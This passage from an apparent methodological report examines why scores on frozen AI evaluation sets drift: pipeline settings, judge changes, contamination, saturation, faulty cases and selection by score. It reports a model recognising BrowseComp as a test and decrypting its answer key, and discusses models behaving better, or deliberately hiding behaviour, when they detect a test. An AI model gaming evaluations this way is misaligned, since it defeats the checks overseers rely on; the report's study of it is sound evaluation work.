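Past failures are still useful for checking whether a particular fault has come back. Software developers keep old tests for this reason, and Kiela and colleagues make the same comparison when they advise against discarding earlier rounds. If a chatbot once gave out a customer's address, the team will want to rerun that prompt on every new version, even if it is unrepresentative. The result is a list of faults that still occur, and the team shouldn't plot it as a failure rate that started at 100%.

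A single new failure on this list shows that the model can still fail on that prompt, provided that the judge scored it correctly. A single pass is much weaker evidence of a fix, since a prompt that triggers the failure a quarter of the time will still produce a pass on three runs out of four if nothing has been fixed. The team needs 11 passes in a row to make such a run of luck less than 5% likely. Two passes are enough for a prompt that triggers the failure 80% of the time, but one that triggers it 2% of the time needs 149.

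## If the cases stay the same, what else can move the score?

Suppose the team stores its 200 cases, checks that no character has changed, and still sees the failure rate go from 20% in spring to 26% in autumn. The cases can't explain the rise, but between the two runs the company that hosts the judge may have updated it, a colleague may have raised the limit on answer length, and the model may have moved to other servers.

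How a team can measure the effect of each of these changes depends on whether the change acts before or after the target model finishes its response. The team can repeat every later step (extracting an answer from the text, judging it, averaging the results) on stored responses, even if the old model no longer exists. A change that acts earlier affects the response itself, so the team can measure its effect only by collecting new responses.

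### An audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, used this distinction to audit eight tests of cybersecurity knowledge, with 48,662 questions and 10 models. They write the score of a model *m* on a benchmark as a chain of steps:

$$S(m) = A\big(E(I(m, P(D)))\big)$$

*D* is the set of cases, *P* the prompt template, *I* the generation of responses, *E* the extraction and scoring of answers, and *A* the averaging. To see what a change in *E* or *A* does, they *re-scored* the stored responses. For a change in *P* or *I*, they had to *re-generate* them. The table gives the largest effect they found on any one model, always with the same questions:

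| What changed | Largest effect, in points | Can re-scoring remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt style (plain, with examples, or step by step) | 40 | No |
| Text at which generation stops | 85.9 | No |
| Limit on answer length | 81.1 | No |
| Sampling settings | 40.0 | No |
| Rule for extracting the answer | 79.7 | Yes |
| Credit for related answers | 30.0 | Yes |
| Treatment of unreadable answers | 99.8 | Yes |

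The 85.9-point effect comes from a benchmark that stops generation at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, and it produced a line break before any answer, so it scored 0.0%. When Berriche and colleagues let it finish, it scored 85.9%. Re-scoring the original outputs could not have recovered those answers, because the model had never written them.

On another benchmark, the limit was five tokens (pieces of words), but the service hosting GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16, so every request failed. GPT-5.4 still scored 0.3% because the scoring program found some matching letters in the error messages. With a limit of 16, it scored 81.4%.

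The largest effect came from changing how unreadable answers were scored, with the responses themselves unchanged. Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were right. It scores 100.0% if unreadable answers are left out and 0.2% if they count as wrong. A safety team faces the same choice when a conversation breaks off or the judge returns no verdict. If conversations with a new version break off more often and the team drops those cases, the two versions' scores no longer cover the same cases, even though the stored set is identical.

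These are extreme figures. Among the eight models affected by the extraction rule, the median effect was 1.3 points, and the median range across prompt styles was 7 points. Someone who sees a score of 0.0% will look for a fault, but they can easily mistake a 5-point artefact for a real regression.

Berriche and colleagues also reran all 10 models under one standard set of rules, and nine rose or fell at least three places on at least one benchmark. Every shift of that size kept its direction in at least 97.7% of resampled question sets, so random variation in the questions doesn't explain them. But the standard rules fixed outright faults, so a team whose setup already works should expect smaller shifts from ordinary changes.

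### Prompts, tools and servers

A new prompt template rarely changes every model's score by the same amount. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) compared two common ways of presenting the science questions in ARC Challenge. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with one and 72.4% with the other, while Llama-2-7B scored 43.5% and 42.8%, so Mistral's lead grew from 6.6 to 29.6 points. Both models are old, but the 40-point range across prompt styles in the cybersecurity audit comes from much newer ones. If the team changes its template, it has to rerun the old version with the new template.

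The same applies to a new rollout model, which shifted the scores considerably in the Bloom tests described earlier. Rejudging the old conversations can't show how they would have gone with the new rollout model.

An agent's score also depends on its tools and the program that connects them to the model (the *harness* or *scaffold*). Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models at command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, under six harnesses. Apart from any general effect of a harness, its effect on individual models varied with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The published error bars, which cover only the variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. Once Messing included the variation between tasks and harnesses,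 they separated none.

Some evaluators change the scaffold on purpose. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, chooses a suitable scaffold for each new model and adjusts it to remove spurious failures, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This makes sense if the aim is to find out what each model can do, but the difference between two models' scores then includes the effect of their different scaffolds.

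A model may not reproduce its earlier text even when every setting has been recorded. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, ran one model on two machines with random sampling switched off. The outputs diverged after a few hundred tokens because the machines added rounded numbers in a different order. Teams should therefore compare scores between runs and not expect identical wording.

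### A new judge or rubric

A change of judge is easier to deal with if the team has kept the whole conversations and not just the verdicts. Suppose the old judge gave version 1 a failure rate of 20% in spring, and a new judge gives version 2 a rate of 26% in autumn. The team runs the new judge on version 1's stored conversations and gets 25%, so 5 of the 6 points came from the change of judge. This check takes 200 judgments and no new runs of version 1.

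A new judge matters more when the rubric leaves more room for interpretation. In the cybersecurity audit, where the questions have answer keys, Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced GPT-5.4 as judge and rescored nine models' stored answers. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of 437,508 verdicts, and no model's score moved by more than 0.22 points. When Kaplan had judges rate the overall quality of answers from 1 to 7, Claude Opus 5's ratings averaged 0.36 points lower than Claude Sonnet 5's. That gap exceeds the 0.3 points he had set as the smallest difference of practical interest, so switching judges halfway through would have produced a false finding. The judges still ranked the systems in the same order.

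Safety verdicts may be even more sensitive. Messing had three judges assess 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using several versions of the judging instructions. Differences in the judges' general severity accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions contributed less than 0.5% by itself, but 12.4% by affecting the judges differently.

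The usual standard error leaves all of this out. In Messing's safety and political-ideology applications, it was 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected error, so the corrected error was about 2 to 3 times as large. The running example's error of 2.8 points would become roughly 6 to 9 points if the same proportions held.

Larger samples make the problem worse. Messing used data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, to check how often a 95% interval based on one judge and one prompt contained the average over all the judges and prompts. It did so about 95% of the time with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. More matches narrow the interval but don't move it closer to that average.

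Messing's corrected error is right for a claim about the level of a score, such as "this model gives unsafe answers 6% of the time". It is too large for a comparison of two versions by the same judge, because the judge's general severity cancels out of the difference. The judge may still be harsher on one version than on the other, and Messing's calculation doesn't include that.

### METR's corrected curve

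A score can change even if the responses and the verdicts on them stay the same. METR reports a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model should complete half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve to the results on tasks of different lengths. For a task of length *t*, the chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, the fitting program also contained a penalty on large values of *β*, which made all the curves too shallow. Removing it reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%, as METR (2026) explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. Unlike the enlarged task suite that METR (2026) had introduced in January, this correction involved no new tasks.

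The error differed between models, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a strong model completes 90% of one-hour tasks. With *β* = 1, the curve through that point gives a horizon of 9 hours, and with *β* = 0.9, it gives about 11.5. For a weak model that completes 10% of one-hour tasks, the same change lowers the horizon from 6.7 minutes to 5.2. The penalty tended to raise strong models' horizons and lower weak ones', which made progress between them look faster than it was. Subtracting one model's horizon from another's would not have removed the error, but METR had stored the results of every run, so it could recalculate the whole series.

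The choice of curve can affect the score in odd ways even when the program has no bugs. When METR's analyst replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The better results on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, though the results mostly stay within METR's very wide error bars.

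Simpler averages involve choices too. Biderman and colleagues note that scores on MMLU, a test with 57 subjects, differ by several points depending on whether each question or each subject counts equally. A team that changes its formula should apply the new one to the stored results of every earlier version before it plots a new score.

### Measuring the same model twice

The team can measure how much its scores vary without any change to the model by testing one model twice and comparing the results. This is called a *null test*. Both samples come from the same model, so the true difference between them is zero, even if the judge is biased.

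Kaplan built such a test into the study of behavioural drift described earlier. Each model answered every prompt twice in each configuration. Across 40 configurations, the two samples' rates of acceptable answers on self-interest typically differed by about 3 points, but these differences mostly cancelled out, averaging 0.6 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 configurations, the number expected by chance.

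A judge that gave every answer the same mark would also pass a null test. Kaplan therefore checked that the test responds to real changes as well. He fine-tuned models (trained them further) on 6,000 medical questions, replacing a known share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. The table shows how far one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, then fell on self-interest, in points below the version trained only on correct answers:

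| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning switched on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Reasoning switched off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |

With reasoning off, the score falls steadily as the share of harmful training answers rises, so the test does detect drift. With reasoning on, the same weights show almost no drop until that share reaches 90%. Whether the target reasons before answering is therefore a setting to record with the score. It also affects ordinary models. The original Qwen gave acceptable answers 95.6% of the time with reasoning on and 82.8% with it off. A team that switched reasoning off to save money would see its score fall by about 13 points with no change to the model or cases.

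When Kaplan finds no drift, he reports how much drift is still possible. He takes the 90% interval for the difference and gives the smallest range around zero that contains it. For the model trained on 75% harmful answers, with reasoning on, this range is plus or minus 3 points. This is much more useful than reporting "no significant change", but it applies only to the configuration he tested, since there was a 30-point drop with reasoning off.

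The ranges are wider for models nearer the middle of the scale, whose answers vary more. Kaplan would need 50 to 140 questions, instead of 30, to detect a 5-point change in those models. His test of harmful requests, with 35 questions and no paraphrases, could detect only changes of 11 to 23 points. Differences between very low failure rates are even harder to detect. Telling 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

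Two samples taken on the same day can't reveal changes that happen over months. Kaplan ran the original Qwen in every session as a control, and its scores differed by up to about 3 points between servers. That is as large as the smallest drift he could detect, and his range of plus or minus 3 points doesn't account for this variation. The differences between servers may have been noise, since they were no longer significant once he excluded replies that took no position. For a series that runs over months, a more informative null test is to rerun an old version with the current setup and compare the result with its stored score.

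In his study of output quality, Kaplan used another kind of null test to find software faults. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes the next few tokens, and the full model accepts or rejects them by a rule that leaves the output probabilities unchanged, apart from rounding. If the scores change anyway, the likely cause is a fault in the program. During development, this test exposed two defects that would otherwise have looked like differences in quality.

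### When a judge's bias cancels

Kaplan argues that a test for drift doesn't need a judge more capable than the model it judges. The judge may have blind spots and biases, but if they are the same before and after the change, they cancel in the comparison.

Suppose the judge catches a share *s* of real failures and wrongly marks a share *f* of acceptable answers as failures. For a true failure rate *p*, the measured rate is

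$$sp + f(1 - p) = f + (s - f)\,p$$

and the measured difference between two versions is

$$(s - f)(p_2 - p_1)$$

The constant *f* cancels when one score is subtracted from another, as Kaplan says, but the remaining difference is the real one multiplied by *s* − *f*. The model he used to label medical advice recognised 77% of known harmful answers (*s* = 0.77) and raised no false alarms on correct ones (*f* = 0), so a real rise of 10 points would appear as 7.7. A null test would still give zero and a real change would still appear in the right direction, but the scores would understate its size.

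The argument fails if the judge's error rates differ between the versions. Suppose version 1 fails 20% of cases and the judge catches 90% of those failures, while version 2 fails 26% in subtler ways and the judge catches only 70%. The measured failure rates are 18.0% and 18.2%, which hides almost all of the six-point regression. A null test can't detect this, because it compares a model only with itself. Kaplan acknowledges the extreme case, in which the whole change is in failures the judge can't detect. To check for the milder case, people would have to label a sample of stored responses from both versions, since the judge's accuracy on version 1 is weak evidence of its accuracy on version 2.

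Kaplan considers it a more serious limit that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, however good the judge is. Two judges rated how much his questions looked like test questions, and the scores were about 6 out of 7. The most test-like questions showed no more or less drift than the others, which offers some reassurance about accidental drift but none about a model that deliberately hides its behaviour.

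### Models that change behind an unchanged name

A company can update a hosted model without changing the name customers use to call it, so a team may test two different models and believe it has tested the same one twice. The judge and the rollout model can change in the same way. For this reason, Berriche and colleagues record the time of each run along with the model's identifier.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one such name, two months apart. According to Kaplan, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Kaplan also notes that this study, like the others he reviews on drift in deployed models, doesn't state how small a change it could detect. A company may replace a model without changing its name, but a changed score isn't enough to show that it did.

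Even a change far larger than the noise can be misread. In Chen, Zaharia and Zou's comparison of model versions, discussed earlier, the same version disagreed with itself on only 2.8% or 7.0% of repeated questions, according to Kaplan. Noise therefore can't explain GPT-4's collapse on the prime numbers, but a change of habit can. Imagine a model that ignores the number and says "prime" with probability *g*. On a set of primes alone, its accuracy is *g*. On a set with equal numbers of primes and composites it is

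$$\tfrac{1}{2}g + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - g) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever *g* is. A change in such a model's habit can move its score on the primes from one end of the scale to the other without moving the balanced score at all. A safety test made up only of harmful requests has the same weakness, because a model that starts refusing everything gets a perfect score. Harmless requests in the stored set would expose the change.

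To detect silent updates, the team can keep a control model whose weights it holds, such as an open model, and run it on the stored cases every time. If the hosted chatbot's score changes and the control's doesn't, the cause is probably the chatbot or its servers. If both change, the team should first check the judge, the template and the other shared parts. It shouldn't simply subtract the control's change from the chatbot's. Subtracting would raise the standard error in the running example from 2.2 points to about 3.0, and it would be correct only if the change in setup had affected both models equally. The results for prompts and harnesses give little reason to expect that.

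## How does a frozen set lose its value with age and use?

Frozen cases can become less useful over time because the models and the team change while the text of the cases stays the same. Later models may have been trained on the cases, or may recognise them as a test. They may also pass nearly all the cases, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. Errors in the cases then cause a growing share of the remaining failures. The team may also have chosen versions by their scores on the set, which inflates those scores.

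### Cases in the training data

Language models are trained largely on text from the web, so a published set can end up in the training data of later models, which is called *contamination*. Suppose a new version of the chatbot was trained on 60 of the 200 stored cases, along with comments on how a good chatbot should respond, and now passes all 60. If it still fails 20% of the other 140, its failure rate on the set falls from 20% to 14%, although it would treat a new user no better than before.

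The clearest recent evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a coding test of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, where the original bug fixes are also public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem over 15 turns, to try to draw out details that could only have come from training. Because GPT-5 was given the solutions, a judge model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some problems, and Gemini 3 Flash did so from a problem's identifier alone.

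OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible. In one, the scoring tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which software release had added it. A comparable warning sign in a conversation test would be the target mentioning a detail before the simulated user has supplied it.

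OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected models' exposure to the test, and stopped reporting them. It published examples of models recalling the test but not how often this happened, so nobody can tell how many points of the best score, 80.9%, came from contamination.

There is less evidence for safety tests. Gupta and colleagues name contamination as a risk for hand-built safety evaluations but describe no case of it. Contamination could also either raise or lower a safety score. A model trained on an article explaining why a reply was harmful might learn to avoid such replies, while a model trained on a published transcript of another model sabotaging its task might learn to imitate the sabotage.

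A team can look for contamination without questioning the model. It generates a fresh batch from the old configuration and runs two versions on both sets, one trained before the stored set became public and one trained after. With invented results:

| | Stored set | Fresh batch |
|---|---|---|
| Version trained before publication | 20% | 27% |
| Version trained after publication | 14% | 26% |
| Apparent improvement | 6 points | 1 point |

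The fresh batch is harder for both versions, which proves nothing by itself. The later version's advantage also shrinks from 6 points to 1, which is a warning sign. With 200 cases in each set and the paired error of 2.2 points from earlier, this 5-point drop has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so it could be chance. The team would need about 310 cases in each set for a drop of this size to reach two standard errors. Even then, contamination would be only one possible explanation, because a later version that recognises the stored set would produce the same pattern.

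### Models that recognise the test

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found the answers to BrowseComp, a 1,266-question test of web research, while taking it. According to The Decoder, the model noticed a question's unusual structure, suspected it was being evaluated and identified the test. The correct answers were online but encrypted, and the key was in the public source code, so the model wrote a program to decrypt them. When its web tool couldn't process the file, it found another copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

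pkm-wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, a summary of Anthropic's account, reports that this happened in two runs. Anthropic found 11 problems where the answer came from benchmark materials, mostly through ordinary leaks such as papers and blog posts. That is 0.9% of the test, so the leaks can't have raised the score by more than about a point. But the two runs show that encrypting a public set gives little protection against a model that can search the web and run code, at least when the key is public too.

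A test of delusional conversations has no answer key to memorise, but a model may behave better once it recognises the test. Suppose two versions of a model each fail 20% of the cases they take for real conversations and 5% of those they recognise as tests. If the first version recognises 10% of the cases and the second recognises 40%, the failure rate falls from 18.5% to 14%, even though both versions treat real users the same way.

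Age matters only for part of this problem. A model can recognise a particular set because people have written about it, which becomes more likely the longer the set has been public. It can also notice that a conversation looks staged, even if the case is new. Kaplan's judges found the questions in his drift test very test-like, and the questions would probably have seemed so on the day he wrote them.

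The team can look for signs that a model recognises the test by searching the transcripts, and the model's reasoning where available, for remarks about being tested or the name of a benchmark. If the share of transcripts containing such remarks rises from version to version, that suggests recognition is increasing. Finding no such remarks is only weak evidence that the model did not recognise the test, because it may do so without writing that down.

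### Scores near the ceiling

Mean scores on widely used safety tests have reached 99% or more in one collection and 97.5% in another, as Deniz and colleagues report, and SSP-Bench's harder cases spread the same models out again. Near the ceiling, a set loses its power to show improvement. If version 1 fails 2 of the 200 cases, version 2 can improve on it by at most two cases. Two versions have to disagree on at least six cases, all in the same direction, before the difference is significant at the 5% level:

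$$2 \times 0.5^5 \approx 0.063 \qquad 2 \times 0.5^6 \approx 0.031$$

So even a perfect version 2 couldn't show a significant improvement. The team can detect saturation by counting the cases on which successive versions differ, which was 22 in the earlier example. Once the count falls to a handful, the team can no longer use the set to rank good versions.

A frozen set can still reveal a serious decline, because a new version that suddenly fails 15 cases stands out. For a safety test, this may be reason enough to keep the set. But a perfect score doesn't show that a chatbot is safe. A version that fails 1% of such cases has a 13% chance of passing all 200, and it would fail 10,000 times a day if it had a million such conversations daily.

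A frozen test set can saturate quickly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### Faults that matter more as models improve

Faulty cases in a frozen set account for a larger share of recorded failures as the versions being tested improve. Suppose the rubric for 10 of the 200 cases wrongly counts a sensible reply as a failure, so that every version fails them. A version that fails 20% of the 190 sound cases has a recorded failure rate of 24%, and about a fifth of its recorded failures are false. A much better version that fails 2% of the sound cases has a recorded failure rate of 6.9%, but nearly three-quarters of its recorded failures are false, so the team would spend most of its effort on errors in its own test.

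The flaws in SWE-bench Verified came to light in the same way. After an initial period of rapid progress, the best score crept from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It audited the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. At least 59.4% had serious flaws:

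| Flaw | Share of the 138 audited problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct solution needn't have | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

The 59.4% applies only to problems chosen because a strong model struggled with them. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. If all 82 were impossible, a model without inside knowledge could score at most 83.6%, and the best score of 80.9% was already close to that maximum. Scores had levelled off at least partly because some of the problems were broken.

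SWE-Bench Pro had similar faults. In the later audit, an automated pipeline with human supervision flagged 27.4% of its 731 public tasks as broken, and human reviewers judged 34.1% broken. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score between 66% and 73%, but the best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some broken tasks. Tests that let incomplete solutions through explain part of this. Prior knowledge of the tasks or lucky guesses about unstated requirements could explain the rest. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

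Careful authorship doesn't prevent such faults. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch released a corrected set on 12 June. It had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total, according to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

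Correcting a frozen set improves it, but scores from before and after the correction are no longer directly comparable. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced that the new version "shows a significant increase in AI math capabilities". Part of any rise in a model's score between versions must come from the corrections, because answers that were right all along now get credit. Epoch labels the two versions separately and keeps the first available, so readers can avoid mixing them. Rescoring old responses is enough to make the scores comparable only where the stored answer was wrong and the question stayed the same.

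Reviewers should start with the cases that every version fails, or that a strong version fails repeatedly. Reviewing failures won't find faults that cause wrong passes, such as a rubric that accepts harmful replies, so reviewers should also read a random sample of passes.

### Choosing versions by their scores

Even a secret, faultless set gives inflated results if the team uses it to choose what to release. Suppose the team trains 20 versions that would all fail 20% of cases in the long run, tests each on the same 200 cases, and releases the one with the lowest failure rate. The best of 20 independent results is on average about 1.87 standard errors better than the true value. If the versions' errors have a correlation of ρ, part of the error is common to all of them and gives none an advantage, so the expected overstatement is

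$$1.87 \times 2.83 \times \sqrt{1 - \rho}$$

in percentage points. With independent errors this is 5.3 points, and the chosen version appears to fail only 14.7% of the time. With a correlation of 0.7 it is 2.9 points, and the apparent rate is 17.1%. The team would report an improvement where there was none.

Part of this overstatement disappears if the team reruns the chosen version. Under the noise split assumed earlier, five-sixths of the 2.9 points is prediction noise. The other 0.5 points comes from a fit to these particular cases, which a rerun on the same cases will reproduce and only unseen cases can expose. If the model always gave the same answers, a rerun would reproduce the whole overstatement.

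Choosing by score is still worthwhile when the versions really differ. If their true failure rates vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the chosen version will look about 4.7 points better than average, and about 3 of those points will be real.

The risk grows faster when the team uses each score to decide what to try next, which statisticians call *adaptive* reuse. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a simple attack on a competition with yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The kept submissions are right slightly more often than chance on the scored questions, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 scored questions, 400 random submissions should be enough for a combined score of about 57%. The same entry would still score about 50% on any other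 questions, because the attacker has learned nothing about the subject.

A team does something similar if it tests 20 changes to a system prompt one by one and then adopts every change that lowered the failure rate. For *k* versions and *n* cases, the possible error grows as follows:

| How the team uses the scores | Possible error grows like | Increase from 20 to 80 versions |
|---|---|---|
| It fixes all the versions before testing any | $\sqrt{\log k / n}$ | 1.2 times |
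| It sees every exact score and adapts freely | $\sqrt{k / n}$ | 2 times |
| It sees a new score only after a clear improvement | $(\log k / n)^{1/3}$ | 1.1 times |

These formulas leave out constant factors and describe bad cases, so they show how quickly the danger increases but don't give an error margin for a set of 200. The last row is Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, which reports a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. In one version, the margin is one standard error of the paired difference, about 2.2 points in the running example. The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score so far, which is usually the one a team cares about.

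Adding random noise to the reported scores also helps. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, proved that reporting exact averages is safe for a number of adaptive questions roughly proportional to the number of cases. With suitable noise, a practical method can answer a number roughly proportional to the square of the number of cases.

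### Why years of reuse did so little harm

In practice, reusing a test set has mostly not caused the overfitting that these results show is possible. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) looked for it in 120 competitions on the platform Kaggle, whose competitions Dwork and colleagues had cited as clear evidence of overfitting to a reused test. Kaggle scores entries on a public part of the test data during a competition and uses a private part for the final ranking, so a large gap between the two scores would reveal overfitting. The paper found little of it, and even among the best entries the effect was typically less than 1 point of accuracy. Models also kept nearly the same order on the rebuilt ImageNet set, which suggests that almost a decade of reusing the original had caused little overfitting.

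One explanation is that the models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. By a rough calculation, that corresponds to a correlation of 0.6, which would cut the overstatement from choosing the best-scoring model by more than a third.

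Developers' habits may also limit overfitting to a frozen set. Blum and Hardt point out that a developer who only checks whether a new model clearly beats the previous best is in effect following the Ladder. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for good training settings and found no overtuning (overfitting through the choice of settings) in about 60% of them and some in the rest.

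Much of this reassurance may not apply to a stored set of 200 generated cases. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images. By the standard bound, that is enough to measure about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, all to within one percentage point with 95% probability. With 200 cases, the 95% interval for even a single version is about 5.5 points either way. Two of the exceptions that Roelofs and colleagues found were competitions with very little independent test data. One had 90 public cases, and the other had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. A generated set with five variants of each of 40 scenarios is closer to these exceptions than to ImageNet.

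A language model trained on web text may also have read a test case itself, together with its solution and a discussion of it. Kaggle's competitors, by contrast, learned about the hidden answers only through their scores, which carry very little information about any one case. The Kaggle and ImageNet studies measured harm from selection by score, so they don't rule out harm from this kind of exposure, which the SWE-bench audit shows does happen. The Kaggle and ImageNet results probably do apply to a team that compares similar versions on a large private set.

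### What fresh cases cure

A new batch from the same seed configuration solves some of these problems and leaves others as they were:

| Problem with the stored set | With a new batch from the same configuration |
|---|---|
| The model has memorised the cases | Solved until the new cases leak |
| The model recognises this particular set | Solved, unless the style of the cases gives them away |
| Almost every version passes | Unchanged, because the new cases are about as easy |
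| Some cases or rubrics are faulty | New faults appear at about the same rate |
| The team chose versions by their scores on the set | Solved for the first score on the new batch |

A model can also learn the whole distribution the cases come from, without memorising any of them. Suppose a developer trains the chatbot on 10,000 conversations from the same generator. Its failure rate might fall to 5% on both the stored set and a fresh batch, yet stay at 20% with real users. The contamination check above would not detect the problem, because it compares stored cases with fresh ones.

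Whether this is a problem depends on what the cases stand for. If a program generates mazes and a model learns to solve every maze the program can produce, the model has learned the skill the test was meant to measure. But a generated conversation about a telepathic dog stands in for what real people write, and the generator covers only part of that. To find out whether the improvement extends beyond that part, the team needs cases from a different source.

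### Keeping the cases private

A team can try to prevent cases from leaking instead of replacing them afterward. OpenAI recommends tests that experts write privately and, for public sets, passwords and canary strings. A canary string is a unique marker that lets developers filter a file out of their training data, so it works only if they filter for it.

A private test set may not be fully private. Epoch has published 12 of the 350 original FrontierMath problems and keeps the rest private, but OpenAI funded the project and has exclusive access to a subset. Any evaluator who tests a hosted model also sends the prompts to the company that runs it, so their secrecy depends on what that company does with its logs. Twelve public problems are too few to check for leaks by comparing public and private scores, because the standard error on 12 problems is 14 percentage points at a score of 50%.

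Secrecy also keeps outsiders from repeating the measurement or pointing out mistakes, and FrontierMath shows that a private set can contain a great many errors. A secret set can still become saturated, and secrecy doesn't prevent selection by the team that owns the set.

To guard against the effects of selecting versions by their scores, the team needs a reserve set that even it rarely uses. When it first builds the test, it can generate 600 cases, divide them at random into three sets of 200, and use one for daily work, one for release decisions and one only when the other two disagree. Because all three come from the same pool, a version that does clearly better on the daily set than on the release set has probably been fitted to the daily one. Splitting the cases makes each score less precise, since the standard error with 200 cases is about 1.7 times as large as with 600.

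The team can make a reserve last longer by limiting what it learns from each use. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a program, Thresholdout, through which the analyst checks results against the reserved data. If a result on the working data agrees with the result on the reserve, the program confirms only that they agree. If it doesn't, the program returns the reserve result with random noise added. Confirmations reveal so little that the team can ask for a very large number of them, but each failed check uses up some of the reserve.

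## Can a model be fitted to the phrasings of one generator?

A chatbot can score higher on every test case one generator writes without treating real users any better. This can happen when the cases share features unrelated to the behaviour under test, and the chatbot, its system prompt or a filter in front of it reacts to those features.

Suppose the generator in the running example has a habit. In 60% of its cases, the user calls the delusion a "gift" and asks for help developing it. The team reads the failures and adds a line to the system prompt telling the chatbot to suggest talking to a trusted friend whenever a user mentions a special gift. The failure rate on those cases falls from 20% to 5%, and on all the others it stays at 20%. Suppose also that only one in ten real users with such beliefs talks about a gift:

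| | Share mentioning a gift | Failure rate before | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored set | 60% | 20% | 11% |
| New batch, same generator | 60% | 20% | 11% |
| Real users | 10% | 20% | 18.5% |

The gain is always 15 points times the share of cases with the habit. No case has leaked, and the new batch and the stored set inflate the chatbot's score by the same amount. If the chatbot had picked up the habit in training instead, the team might never find out which feature it was reacting to.

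### New wording in the same style

Regenerating the cases renews their wording but keeps the generator's style. Whether to use one generator or several is therefore a separate choice from whether to freeze or regenerate:

| | One generator | Several generators |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Same wording, one style | Same wording, several styles |
| Regenerated | New wording, one style | New wording, several styles |

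The styles of different models are easy to tell apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected answers to the same prompts from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. It identified the right model for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Shuffling the words of each answer hardly reduced accuracy, so much of the difference between models is in their choice of words. Accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the answers, so some of the difference is not in word choice.

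Answers from one model under different sampling settings were nearly indistinguishable. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier could tell two sampling methods apart at most 59.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Changing the generator's temperature is therefore unlikely to give a batch a new style. Sun and colleagues studied chat answers from 2024 models, not test cases, but there is little reason to expect a model's writing habits to disappear when it writes a scenario. The political questions that different ideation models wrote for Bloom, described earlier, differed in slant and subject as well as wording.

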